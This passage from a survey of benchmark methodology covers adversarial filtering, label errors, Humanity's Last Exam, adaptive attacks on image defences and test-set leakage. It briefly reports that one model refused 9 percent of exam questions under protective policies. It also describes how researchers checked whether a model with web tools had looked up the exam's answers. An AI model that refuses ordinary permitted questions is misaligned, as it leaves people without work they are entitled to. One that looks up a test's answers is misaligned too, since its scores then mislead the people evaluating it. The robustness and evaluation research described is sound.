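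Test items chosen because one model gets them wrong can also be hard for other models, because models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail on the same question. It also can't distinguish a shared misconception from a wrong answer key, because good models will also agree when the key is wrong.

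Models can share errors without all failing on the same items. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models scored 90.5 percent, but 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. For at least 83 percent of the questions the best model missed, then, some other model gave the right answer, though with so many models some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

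Filtering also leaves fewer items, which makes the top of a ranking less reliable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies how luck tends to inflate leading scores. This bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so keeping a tenth of the items would make it about three times as large if nothing else changed.

### Wrong and disputed labels

The concentration of bad labels in the worked example also occurs in real tests. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 23,250 questions from 18 tests that combine text and images. All 12 models were marked wrong on the same 695 questions, and a manual check found that 27.8 percent of these were defective. Some were ambiguous or had a wrong recorded answer. For others, the scoring program could not recognise a correct answer in a different form.

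Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol seemed to get wrong. The model was marked wrong on 22 of 100 questions from UGPhysics, a test of undergraduate physics. The physicists traced 18 of these failures to the question or its recorded answer, three to the grader and one to the model. A new test made from those 22 questions would have consisted mostly of faulty ones.

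Poor writing also makes questions harder for models. Balepur and colleagues estimated question difficulty from models' answers and found that questions with two or more writing flaws tended to be harder than the rest. Anyone who selects hard questions will therefore select badly written ones too.

Many other items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. SNLI and MultiNLI record five people's labels for each evaluation item, so Phang and colleagues could check how often people agreed. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed first, and agreement on the items it kept fell as the target got stronger. Phang and colleagues could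 not tell whether the items it kept were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Bowman notes that even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority label. That person would score zero on a test made up only of those disagreements.

Some surviving failures, however, are model errors rather than the result of bad labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, sampled items from 15 older tests and inspected every one that at least one of several leading models got wrong. For most of the tests, bad items accounted for more than half of the failures. But even after they corrected or removed the bad items, no model got everything right on most of the tests. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, gave the wrong answer when asked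 what "it" was.

### Bowman and Dahl's argument

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial selection even when the labels are right. They include both automatic filtering and questions written to fool a live model. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A clear gain on a good benchmark is strong evidence that a model has become better at the task. The benchmark must therefore cover the full range of language and skills that the task requires, with few clues that let a model do without them.
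2. Adversarial selection keeps the items that a particular model fails. This rule considers only the model's answers, and does not ensure that the remaining items cover the task.
3. The rule can remove items that are easy because of a giveaway clue. But it also removes items that are easy because the model has mastered the skill they test, so that skill may disappear from the benchmark.
4. A later model that lacks the missing skill loses no points for it, and it gains points wherever its errors differ from the target's. Researchers could therefore top the leaderboard with a model that is different but no better, for example by training it on none of the text that the target learned from.
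5. Collecting a model's failures is therefore not sufficient for a useful benchmark. It is not necessary either, because researchers can improve the design, labels and size of an ordinary test instead.

The second model in the worked example benefits in this way when it scores 50 percent. There is also some evidence that coverage changes. Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written against their models included fewer "when" and "how" questions than SQuAD, and that fewer of the answers were dates, names or numbers. But they considered the new questions more varied overall. Wallace and colleagues also found more variety in their twenty-round experiment, so a dataset can lose some kinds of questions without becoming less varied.

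Selecting examples by one model's errors does not guarantee a valid test, but a particular adversarial dataset may still be valid if its makers check it in other ways. Bowman and Dahl's alternative is also expensive. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

Step 3 also removes only the giveaway clues that the target can detect. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times in shuffled order, and removed the questions it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4 percent from the options alone, below the 25 percent expected by chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3 percent.

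The filter found clues that other models could use. On a sample of the removed questions, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52 and 79 percent without seeing the question. But GPT-5.6 could also use clues that Haiku had missed. Some of these clues may depend on legitimate legal knowledge. For example, one wrong option says children under 14 can carry out "various everyday transactions", while the law says "minor" ones, so a model that knows the law can reject that option without reading the question.

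### Unseen models, several targets and human checks

One reply to the charge of unfairness is that models that played no part in selecting the items also do poorly on them. Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, tested this on a dataset for detecting social bias in language inference. They reworded sentences about groups such as men and women, and kept those that at least one of three models got wrong. They did not use a fourth model, ALBERT, in the filtering, but its accuracy still fell from well above 90 percent on the original dataset to 68.9 percent on the new one.

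That is good evidence of transfer, but ALBERT still had the highest score of the four models. ELECTRA, one of the three models used for filtering, scored only 33.8 percent. Part of ALBERT's loss may also come from the rewording. Separating the two effects would require ALBERT's score on the reworded sentences before filtering.

Test makers can also target several models. For *M-GATE*, a test of whether models notice grammatical errors in 30 languages, linguists wrote sentences that had to fool at least two of five models. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) left the companies' strongest models off this panel to avoid building the test around those models' particular weaknesses. Pooling models can also keep rankings stable. Yuan and colleagues removed more than two thirds of their 23,250 questions, including those that 12 models nearly always answered correctly, and the ranking of 27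 models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98). But the models differed greatly in ability, with average scores from 25 to 67 percent, so the result doesn't show that the order of closely matched models would stay the same.

Human checks address the problem of bad labels directly. Using several target models doesn't solve it, and requiring all of them to fail makes it worse. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, at least one of three other people could reproduce the question writer's answer for 87.95 percent of the questions written against BiDAF, 85.41 percent against BERT and 82.63 percent against RoBERTa. Checking was therefore more important with stronger targets, though some of the questions that failed the check were probably valid but too hard for the checkers.

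The linguists who wrote *M-GATE*'s sentences earned money only for those that fooled the models, which gave them an incentive to submit doubtful ones. Two other linguists reviewed each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and either could reject it. They rejected about 17 percent. But the reviewers could see the writer's explanation and each other's verdicts, so their judgments were not independent.

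Reviewers can use answers from many models to decide which questions to check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers across models doesn't fit the rest of the test. Using this method, an expert found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Such checks are also useful for the original datasets, because benchmarks built from them can inherit their mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from source datasets repeated in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants.

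### When the target still comes first

The model a test was built against, or a close relative of it, sometimes still leads the ranking. On *M-GATE*, models from Google and OpenAI lead the grammar ranking even though each company had a weaker model on the panel used to select sentences. To measure the effect of selection, Burkert and colleagues took each company in turn and rescored every model on the sentences that qualified without that company's panel model. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance, and the best model reached only 0.36. Relative to the other models, Meta's gained 0.11, those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07, and Google's gained 0.02, while OpenAI's lost 0.01.

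If selection can only lower the target's score, a lead by the target is strong evidence that it is better than its rivals, and may understate the difference. But that lead does not make the test fair to the others. Meta's models lost more than Google's, so the test exaggerates the gap between those two companies. The new Google and OpenAI models may have avoided most of the penalty because they no longer make the mistakes of the older models on the panel.

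Other steps in making a test can also favour the target. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) describes a set of programming problems that DeepSeek models generated and checked. Its developers expected these steps to favour DeepSeek, so they tried to offset the bias by using another DeepSeek model to filter out easy problems. However, the filter hurt a smaller model from the Qwen family more than it hurt DeepSeek's models, and the checking step helped OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped one of the DeepSeek models.

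Repairing a test can also favour one model if reviewers look only at that model's failures. On UGPhysics, Ansari and colleagues removed defective questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but did not look for ones that only other models had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5 percent and GPT-5.6-Sol 83.0 percent before the repairs; afterwards, Gemini scored 90.9 percent and GPT-5.6-Sol 92.1 percent. The researchers also changed the grading, so the selective review may not explain the reversal. A fairer repair would review every model's failures, or a random sample of all the questions.

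### Does failure show a lack of robustness?

An adversarial image is evidence about robustness because the model classified the original correctly and then failed on a nearly identical copy. The items in ANLI and ImageNet-A have no such originals. A model may fail on an item because it is unusual, difficult in the ordinary sense, or mislabeled.

Jia and Liang's distracting sentences do allow a comparison, since each altered passage has an original. Bowman collected F1 scores for three systems:

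| System | Year | Original SQuAD | AddSent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 42 |
| BERT (base) | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| XLNet (base) | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 20 |

The newer systems were more robust to these sentences and better at the original questions. Bowman complains that researchers continued to cite the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems. He also found papers that cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation or find numerical reasoning difficult, without mentioning that its items were chosen because the target model got them wrong.

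Comparing matched items can also help identify the type of failure. In Baldini and colleagues' dataset, one premise says that the wealth gap between Black and white Americans continues a long trend. This premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis that white people live in clean and stable households, but a model answered "contradiction". The model gave the same wrong answer when the hypothesis was about Black people. The researchers attribute this error to brittleness, because a biased model would probably treat the two groups differently.

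An adversarial score is therefore more informative beside an ordinary one. Bowman and Dahl suggest regular testing on a conventional benchmark, with occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in several systems, so that each system faces its own adversary. If people tried the original 100 items on both models in the worked example, they would find 20 real failures in each, and the models would tie.

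## Exams kept hard by the failures of leading models

HellaSwag, Adversarial NLI and ImageNet-A were all designed to contain items that ordinary people would get right. Some later benchmarks for large language models still require that a model fail each item, but no longer require that people find it easy. Their questions may involve a common misconception, an obscure date or a detail of hummingbird anatomy, and most people would get many of them wrong too.

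### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because the answer is common in its training text. If this explanation is right, larger models should do worse, because they imitate that text better.

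In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues used the largest GPT-3 as the target model. They asked it each of their first questions several times and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. For this step they cite an early version of Wallace and colleagues' Quizbowl study, which built an earlier adversarial dataset. They then wrote 380 more questions based on this experience, without testing them on the model.

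In TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. GPT-3 was truthful 20.4 percent of the time with a standard prompt and 58 percent with one that encouraged it to be truthful. The human score of 94 percent comes from one person with internet access. The gap is wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21 percent for GPT-3 with the better prompt and 87 percent for the person.

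Larger models did worse, but the filter exaggerated the effect. The table gives average truth ratings from 0 to 1. The first column of ratings is calculated from the averages for all questions and for the untested ones.

| Model | 437 questions tested on the target | 380 questions not tested on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 |
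| GPT-3, 175 billion (the target) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.24 | 0.29 |

On the questions that had not been tested on the target model, it was slightly more truthful than the next smaller GPT-3, so the last part of the decline in truthfulness comes from how the questions were selected. The smallest model in each family still did best, and nobody had filtered the questions against GPT-Neo or GPT-J.

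Small models also score higher on truthfulness by saying little. The smallest GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The largest GPT-3 gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative (18.2 percent) than the smallest (14.2 percent). But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question, so evasion doesn't fully explain the gap in truthfulness.

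Lin and colleagues checked whether odd wording was causing the failures by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the trivia, and the largest did well. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. Two outside researchers disagreed with about 6 to 7 percent of the recorded answers, too few to explain the results.

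Lin and colleagues write that poor performance on their test "does indicate a lack of robustness". This is true only in the broad sense that a model can be truthful about ordinary trivia but not about superstitions. A model that repeats the same superstition however the question is worded is stable, but it has learned something false. That is a different fault from changing a right answer because of a trivial edit.

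The multiple-choice version later proved to have giveaway patterns of its own. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a few simple rules could pick the right option 79.6 percent of the time without using the question. Evans, Lin and a colleague then released a version with two options per question. The criticism does not affect the main 2021 results, which came from people judging answers the models had written.

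### SimpleQA and facts that people look up

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions. One asks for the full name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The researchers describe the questions as "adversarially collected against GPT-4 responses", but the rule was fairly weak. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question even if only one answer was wrong. For most of the project all four models were versions of GPT-4, but towards the end the researchers replaced one with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

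To find out whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 44.5% |

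Claude was not used to select the questions and still got fewer right than GPT-4o, which is good evidence that the difficulty was not peculiar to OpenAI's models. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered a higher share of the questions it attempted than GPT-4o did, so the ranking depends on how one treats questions a model declines to answer. Wei and colleagues designed the test partly to measure this behavior, because they wanted to see whether models "know what they know".

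People find these questions easy only when they can look up the answers. When a third person answered a sample of 1,000 and cited sources, 94.4 percent of the answers matched the recorded ones. The models had to answer from memory, and few people could name Comrie's wife that way. A wrong answer may therefore show only that a model lacks a fact and guesses too readily.

Wei and colleagues traced about half of the mismatches to real faults in the questions, and estimated that about 3 percent of the dataset was faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics in the dataset. They made a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the time, an F1 of 55.6. F1 here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

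### How a question got into Humanity's Last Exam

By late 2024, leading models scored above 90 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, set out to make a much harder exam. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, and most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship of the paper.

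A question went through these steps:

1. The contributor wrote a question with a single, checkable answer that a quick web search would not find, and explained the solution.
2. The submission system put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview also tried it. Every model had to fail a short-answer question. One model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.
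3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored the question and suggested improvements.
4. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained chose the final questions from those that had scored well.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models couldn't answer. They produced about 13,000, which went to reviewers. The public exam now has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private to detect models that have only learned the public answers. One public question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

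Earlier adversarial datasets such as HellaSwag collected questions that people found easy but models got wrong. The exam's instructions to reviewers instead favored questions that were hard for people too. In the first round, a question scored higher if it needed graduate-level knowledge. In the second round, which used a scale from 0 to 6, "Easy questions models got wrong" scored 3 and a question fit for the exam scored 5.

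The best score on the full set in the paper was 8.0 percent, by o1. It could score above zero even though it was one of the models that had to fail, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and one model was allowed to be right on each multiple-choice question. Phan and colleagues kept questions that models sometimes get right rather than filter more strictly, and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

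Phan and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The models' stated confidence was far above their accuracy, with calibration errors of more than 70 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that models invent answers. Some of this gap comes from how the questions were selected. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. On a test made from the 20 questions it missed, it would be 80 percent confident and always wrong. A test chosen for a model's failures is therefore a poor measure of that model's overconfidence in general, though it is fairer to later models.

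The makers said they wanted to measure progress and give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. They designed the exam to be the last broad academic test of its kind with closed questions. When Scale AI announced the first results, it described the exam as a test of whether models had "world-class expert-level reasoning and knowledge". Phan and colleagues write that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own, and they do not claim that the exam measures robustness. *Nature* published a version in January 2026 under a plainer title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

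### Audits of the answers

Models will usually all fail a question whose recorded answer is wrong, so the first filter tends to let such questions through, and the experts have to catch them. But the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if this would take more than about five minutes. After the release, they paid people to report errors. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search engine. Scale AI reports that people then checked these by hand, removed the ones that were easy to find online and replaced some of them from a reserve. In April 2025 the organisers finalised the exam at 2,500 questions.

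In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, reported that published evidence contradicted about 29 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the recorded answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and that published figures for Earth's noble gases leave it out.

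The makers responded with a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. From their own audits, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the whole public exam. Phan and colleagues say this rate is in line with other well-known benchmarks, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending. The 29 and 18 percent figures are hard to compare because the audits covered different questions and used different standards. Neither should be applied to the whole exam, about two fifths of which is mathematics.

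Other expert tests have similar faults. Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks, found wrong solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them, and suspect that such errors are hard to eliminate from large benchmarks. The problem is worse when questions no longer have to be easy for people. Any careful reader can see that a HellaSwag question has two good endings, but only a few specialists can tell whether the answer given for a question about a hummingbird's tendons is right.

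### From 8 percent to 74 percent

Scores rose quickly after the first release. The later results in the table come from different versions of the exam and different test conditions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Exam | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (in the original paper) | Full exam | No | 8.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Full exam | No | 56.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Full exam | Yes | 64.7% |
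| Claude Fable 5.2 | Full exam | Yes | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | No | 68% |

Anthropic reported the 74.2 percent in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two scores for Mythos Preview come from a page of notes on an Anthropic model card, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The tools in that test included web search and running code. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used another model to look for cases in which Mythos Preview had found the exam's answers, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. The tools raised the score by about eight points, so some of the failures without them probably came from missing facts or calculation errors.

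If all of the disputed 15.4 percent of answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score about 85 percent on the full exam. A score of 74.2 percent would be much closer to that limit than it is to 100 percent. The limit is approximate because an expert who disagrees with an answer may be mistaken, and a model can sometimes match a wrong answer.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in October 2026 and measured the 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gives models one attempt at each question and no tools, so this score can't be compared directly with the 74.2 percent.

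A model may miss a question because it refused to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, refused 9 percent of the exam's questions because of Anthropic's protective policies. It still scored 53 percent, the highest score at the time. Artificial Analysis lists a score of 55.5 percent on 2,158 text-only questions when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes the questions that Fable 5 refuses.

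### Difficulty and fragility

Choosing questions that several models fail is much like adversarial filtering, which Hendrycks, one of the exam's organisers, had earlier used to make ImageNet-A. A person can see the dragonfly in an ImageNet-A photograph, so a classifier that misses it lacks an ability that ordinary people have. But most people, including surgeons and physicists, would fail the exam's hummingbird question, and nobody would call them fragile for not knowing a fact they had never learned.

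A model may fail that question for the same reason, and the total score does not separate missing knowledge from reasoning mistakes, refusals or errors in the answer key. A rise from 8 to 74 percent is strong evidence that models can answer many more expert questions, but it provides little evidence about whether they have become harder to mislead.

Researchers could test fragility by rewording the questions a model answers correctly, or by adding an irrelevant fact to them. If specialists agreed that the correct answer had not changed but the model now got it wrong, missing knowledge could not explain the failure. A model that scores 70 percent on the exam could fail on a larger share of those questions than a model that scores 20 percent.

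ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, still requires that people can solve each item. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The makers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, though this does not mean everyone would find it easy. At the release, language models that did not reason at length scored 0 percent, and reasoning models scored in single digits. Google reported 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation later declined to run its official test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private puzzles.

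The puzzles need no expert knowledge, so the early scores near zero showed a real gap between models and people, though it closed quickly. The scores did not show the kind of fragility found in the image experiments.

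## A fixed test set compared with an adversary that adapts

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were chosen because models of late 2024 got them wrong. When Claude Fable 5.2 took the exam two years later, nobody had searched for questions that this particular model would fail. The image researchers, by contrast, ran a new search against each network they attacked. The assumption that the adversary responds to the model being tested is the one most easily lost when adversarial examples become a dataset, because each stored item was made in response to a past model and stays the same whatever model takes the test.

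### Why a stored set gives an upper bound

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the perturbation set, as before, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the finite set of changes that a dataset stores for an item $x$. Let $c(x+\delta)$ be 1 if the model answers correctly after the change $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{F}} c(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} c(x+\delta),$$

because every stored change is also a permitted one, and a search over more changes can only find the same minimum or a lower one. Averaging over the items preserves the inequality. Accuracy on the stored changes is therefore an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy.

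Suppose the rules allow four changes to a film review, and a dataset stores two of them, A and B, because both fooled Model 1. A later model, Model 2, trains on the dataset. Model 3 can handle all four changes.

| | A (stored) | B (stored) | C | D | Passes the stored test | Withstands every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | wrong | wrong | right | right | no | no |
| Model 2 | right | right | wrong | right | yes | no |
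| Model 3 | right | right | right | right | yes | yes |

The dataset can't distinguish Model 2 from Model 3, but anyone who tried change C could. A wrong answer on a stored item proves that a model is not robust to the permitted changes, but a model that answers every stored item correctly may still not be robust to them.

The bound holds only if the stored changes are valid, since wrong labels can push a score below the true adversarial accuracy. Both averages must also cover the same items. AdvGLUE kept only items that had fooled its target models, so a score on it does not bound adversarial accuracy on the rest of GLUE.

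A larger dataset won't help if the attack keeps missing the same kind of change. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the loss under one particular attack, unlike the average loss on an ordinary test set, is biased towards making the model look robust. They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss measured under an attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

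Some methods can prove a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that this bound is often far below the true value.

### Image defences that passed the tests of their time

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods of detecting altered images and found ways to evade all of them. One method added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits and trained it on altered images. It detected 98.5 percent of new images that had been altered to fool the original, unprotected network. Those images were like a fixed test set, because they were made without taking the detector into account. When the researchers ran the same attack on the protected network, it succeeded every time, with changes only 10 percent larger on average than those used against the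 original network.

Even an attack designed for a particular defence can be too weak to show how vulnerable that defence is. One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied. It still caught 60 percent of the altered images from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They found that the attack's loss function guided the search poorly, and when they replaced that function, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

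A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient gave an attacker no useful direction even though damaging changes still existed. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Biggio and colleagues had seen a similar problem with gradients in malware detectors in 2013.

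One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the row changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient. The attackers passed each image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. The table shows the results for this defence, two others they attacked, and a denoising defence that Uesato and colleagues attacked. The rows use different images and limits, so they cannot be compared.

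| Defence | Adversarial accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Removing the alteration with a trained denoiser | 75% | 0% |

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method. Adversarial training alone kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the perturbation limit used for thermometer encoding. Adding the encoding had therefore reduced the model's robustness, even though it made the model appear much more robust.

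### The rules that followed

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. Any later change to the defence requires a new attack. They also list signs that an attack is too weak, such as a single step working better than many steps, random search finding failures that gradient search missed, or accuracy staying above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

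Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such advice into a checklist. They ask researchers to state exactly what the attacker may do and then try as hard as possible to break their own defence. In their view, resisting attacks not designed for a particular defence is "necessary but not sufficient".

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test, they substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an attack designed for an earlier one. Accuracy under an adaptive attack is therefore still only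 an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, though usually a tighter one than a fixed test set gives.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, is a compromise because it follows a fixed procedure but searches for new changes to fool each model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than 50 published models. It lowered accuracy below what the original papers had reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

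RobustBench excludes types of model on which standard attacks are unreliable. Its leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.58 percent under AutoAttack and 66.56 percent under the best known attack. A fixed procedure can therefore nearly match the best known attack on the kinds of model it suits, but it is less dependable for new kinds of defence. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the robustness of defences that clean images with diffusion models collapsed in 2025 once researchers calculated the gradients correctly.

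Gilmer and colleagues attribute part of this cycle to unclear rules about who moves first. The 2017 detectors worked well when the attacker moved first but failed when the attacker could study them before moving.

### Public test items in training data

The attacks in a published language dataset are fixed before developers respond to them. Developers can then train on the items, and the resulting model may pass them but still fail on similar new ones, as happened with Jia and Liang's retrained model. Similarly, a fixed collection of prompts meant to draw out content that a model should refuse understates how vulnerable the model is to someone who keeps trying new prompts.

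Training on test items can also happen by accident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that once tasks, their solutions and discussions of them are public, they can end up in training text, search systems and repeated rounds of development.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured such leakage in four base models (models that have only been pretrained). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question, any options and the recorded answer, none of which had been in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Its HumanEval output even included a spelling mistake from the original ("examble"). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base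 reproduced 9.1 percent of HumanEval and 0.8 percent of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated every score with leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 percent, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The new scores are too low, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. But the strict matching rule can miss items that a model learned without reciting them. For example, none of the four models reproduced any of HellaSwag, though they may still have trained on it. They reproduced about 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model may produce one by slightly changing the other.

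### Stored tasks compared with new ones

A more direct check compares a model's scores on stored tasks with its scores on new versions of them. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote them from scratch to limit leakage. A newer test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the solutions to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports two models' results on both versions. *AlgoBench* (2026) similarly compares published programming problems with new variants. In the table, GPT-4o's accuracy on the variants is calculated from the reported gaps.

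| Model | Tasks | Stored version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSWE and MaxxBench | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSWE and MaxxBench | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | AlgoBench, problems from 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | AlgoBench, problems from 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o did much better on old published problems than on recent ones, but its accuracy on the new variants hardly depended on the age of the original. This suggests that it had memorised some of the older problems. However, memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole gap between originals and variants. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so it had little chance to memorise problems published that year, yet it still scored 23.1 points lower on their variants, which may be harder than the originals.

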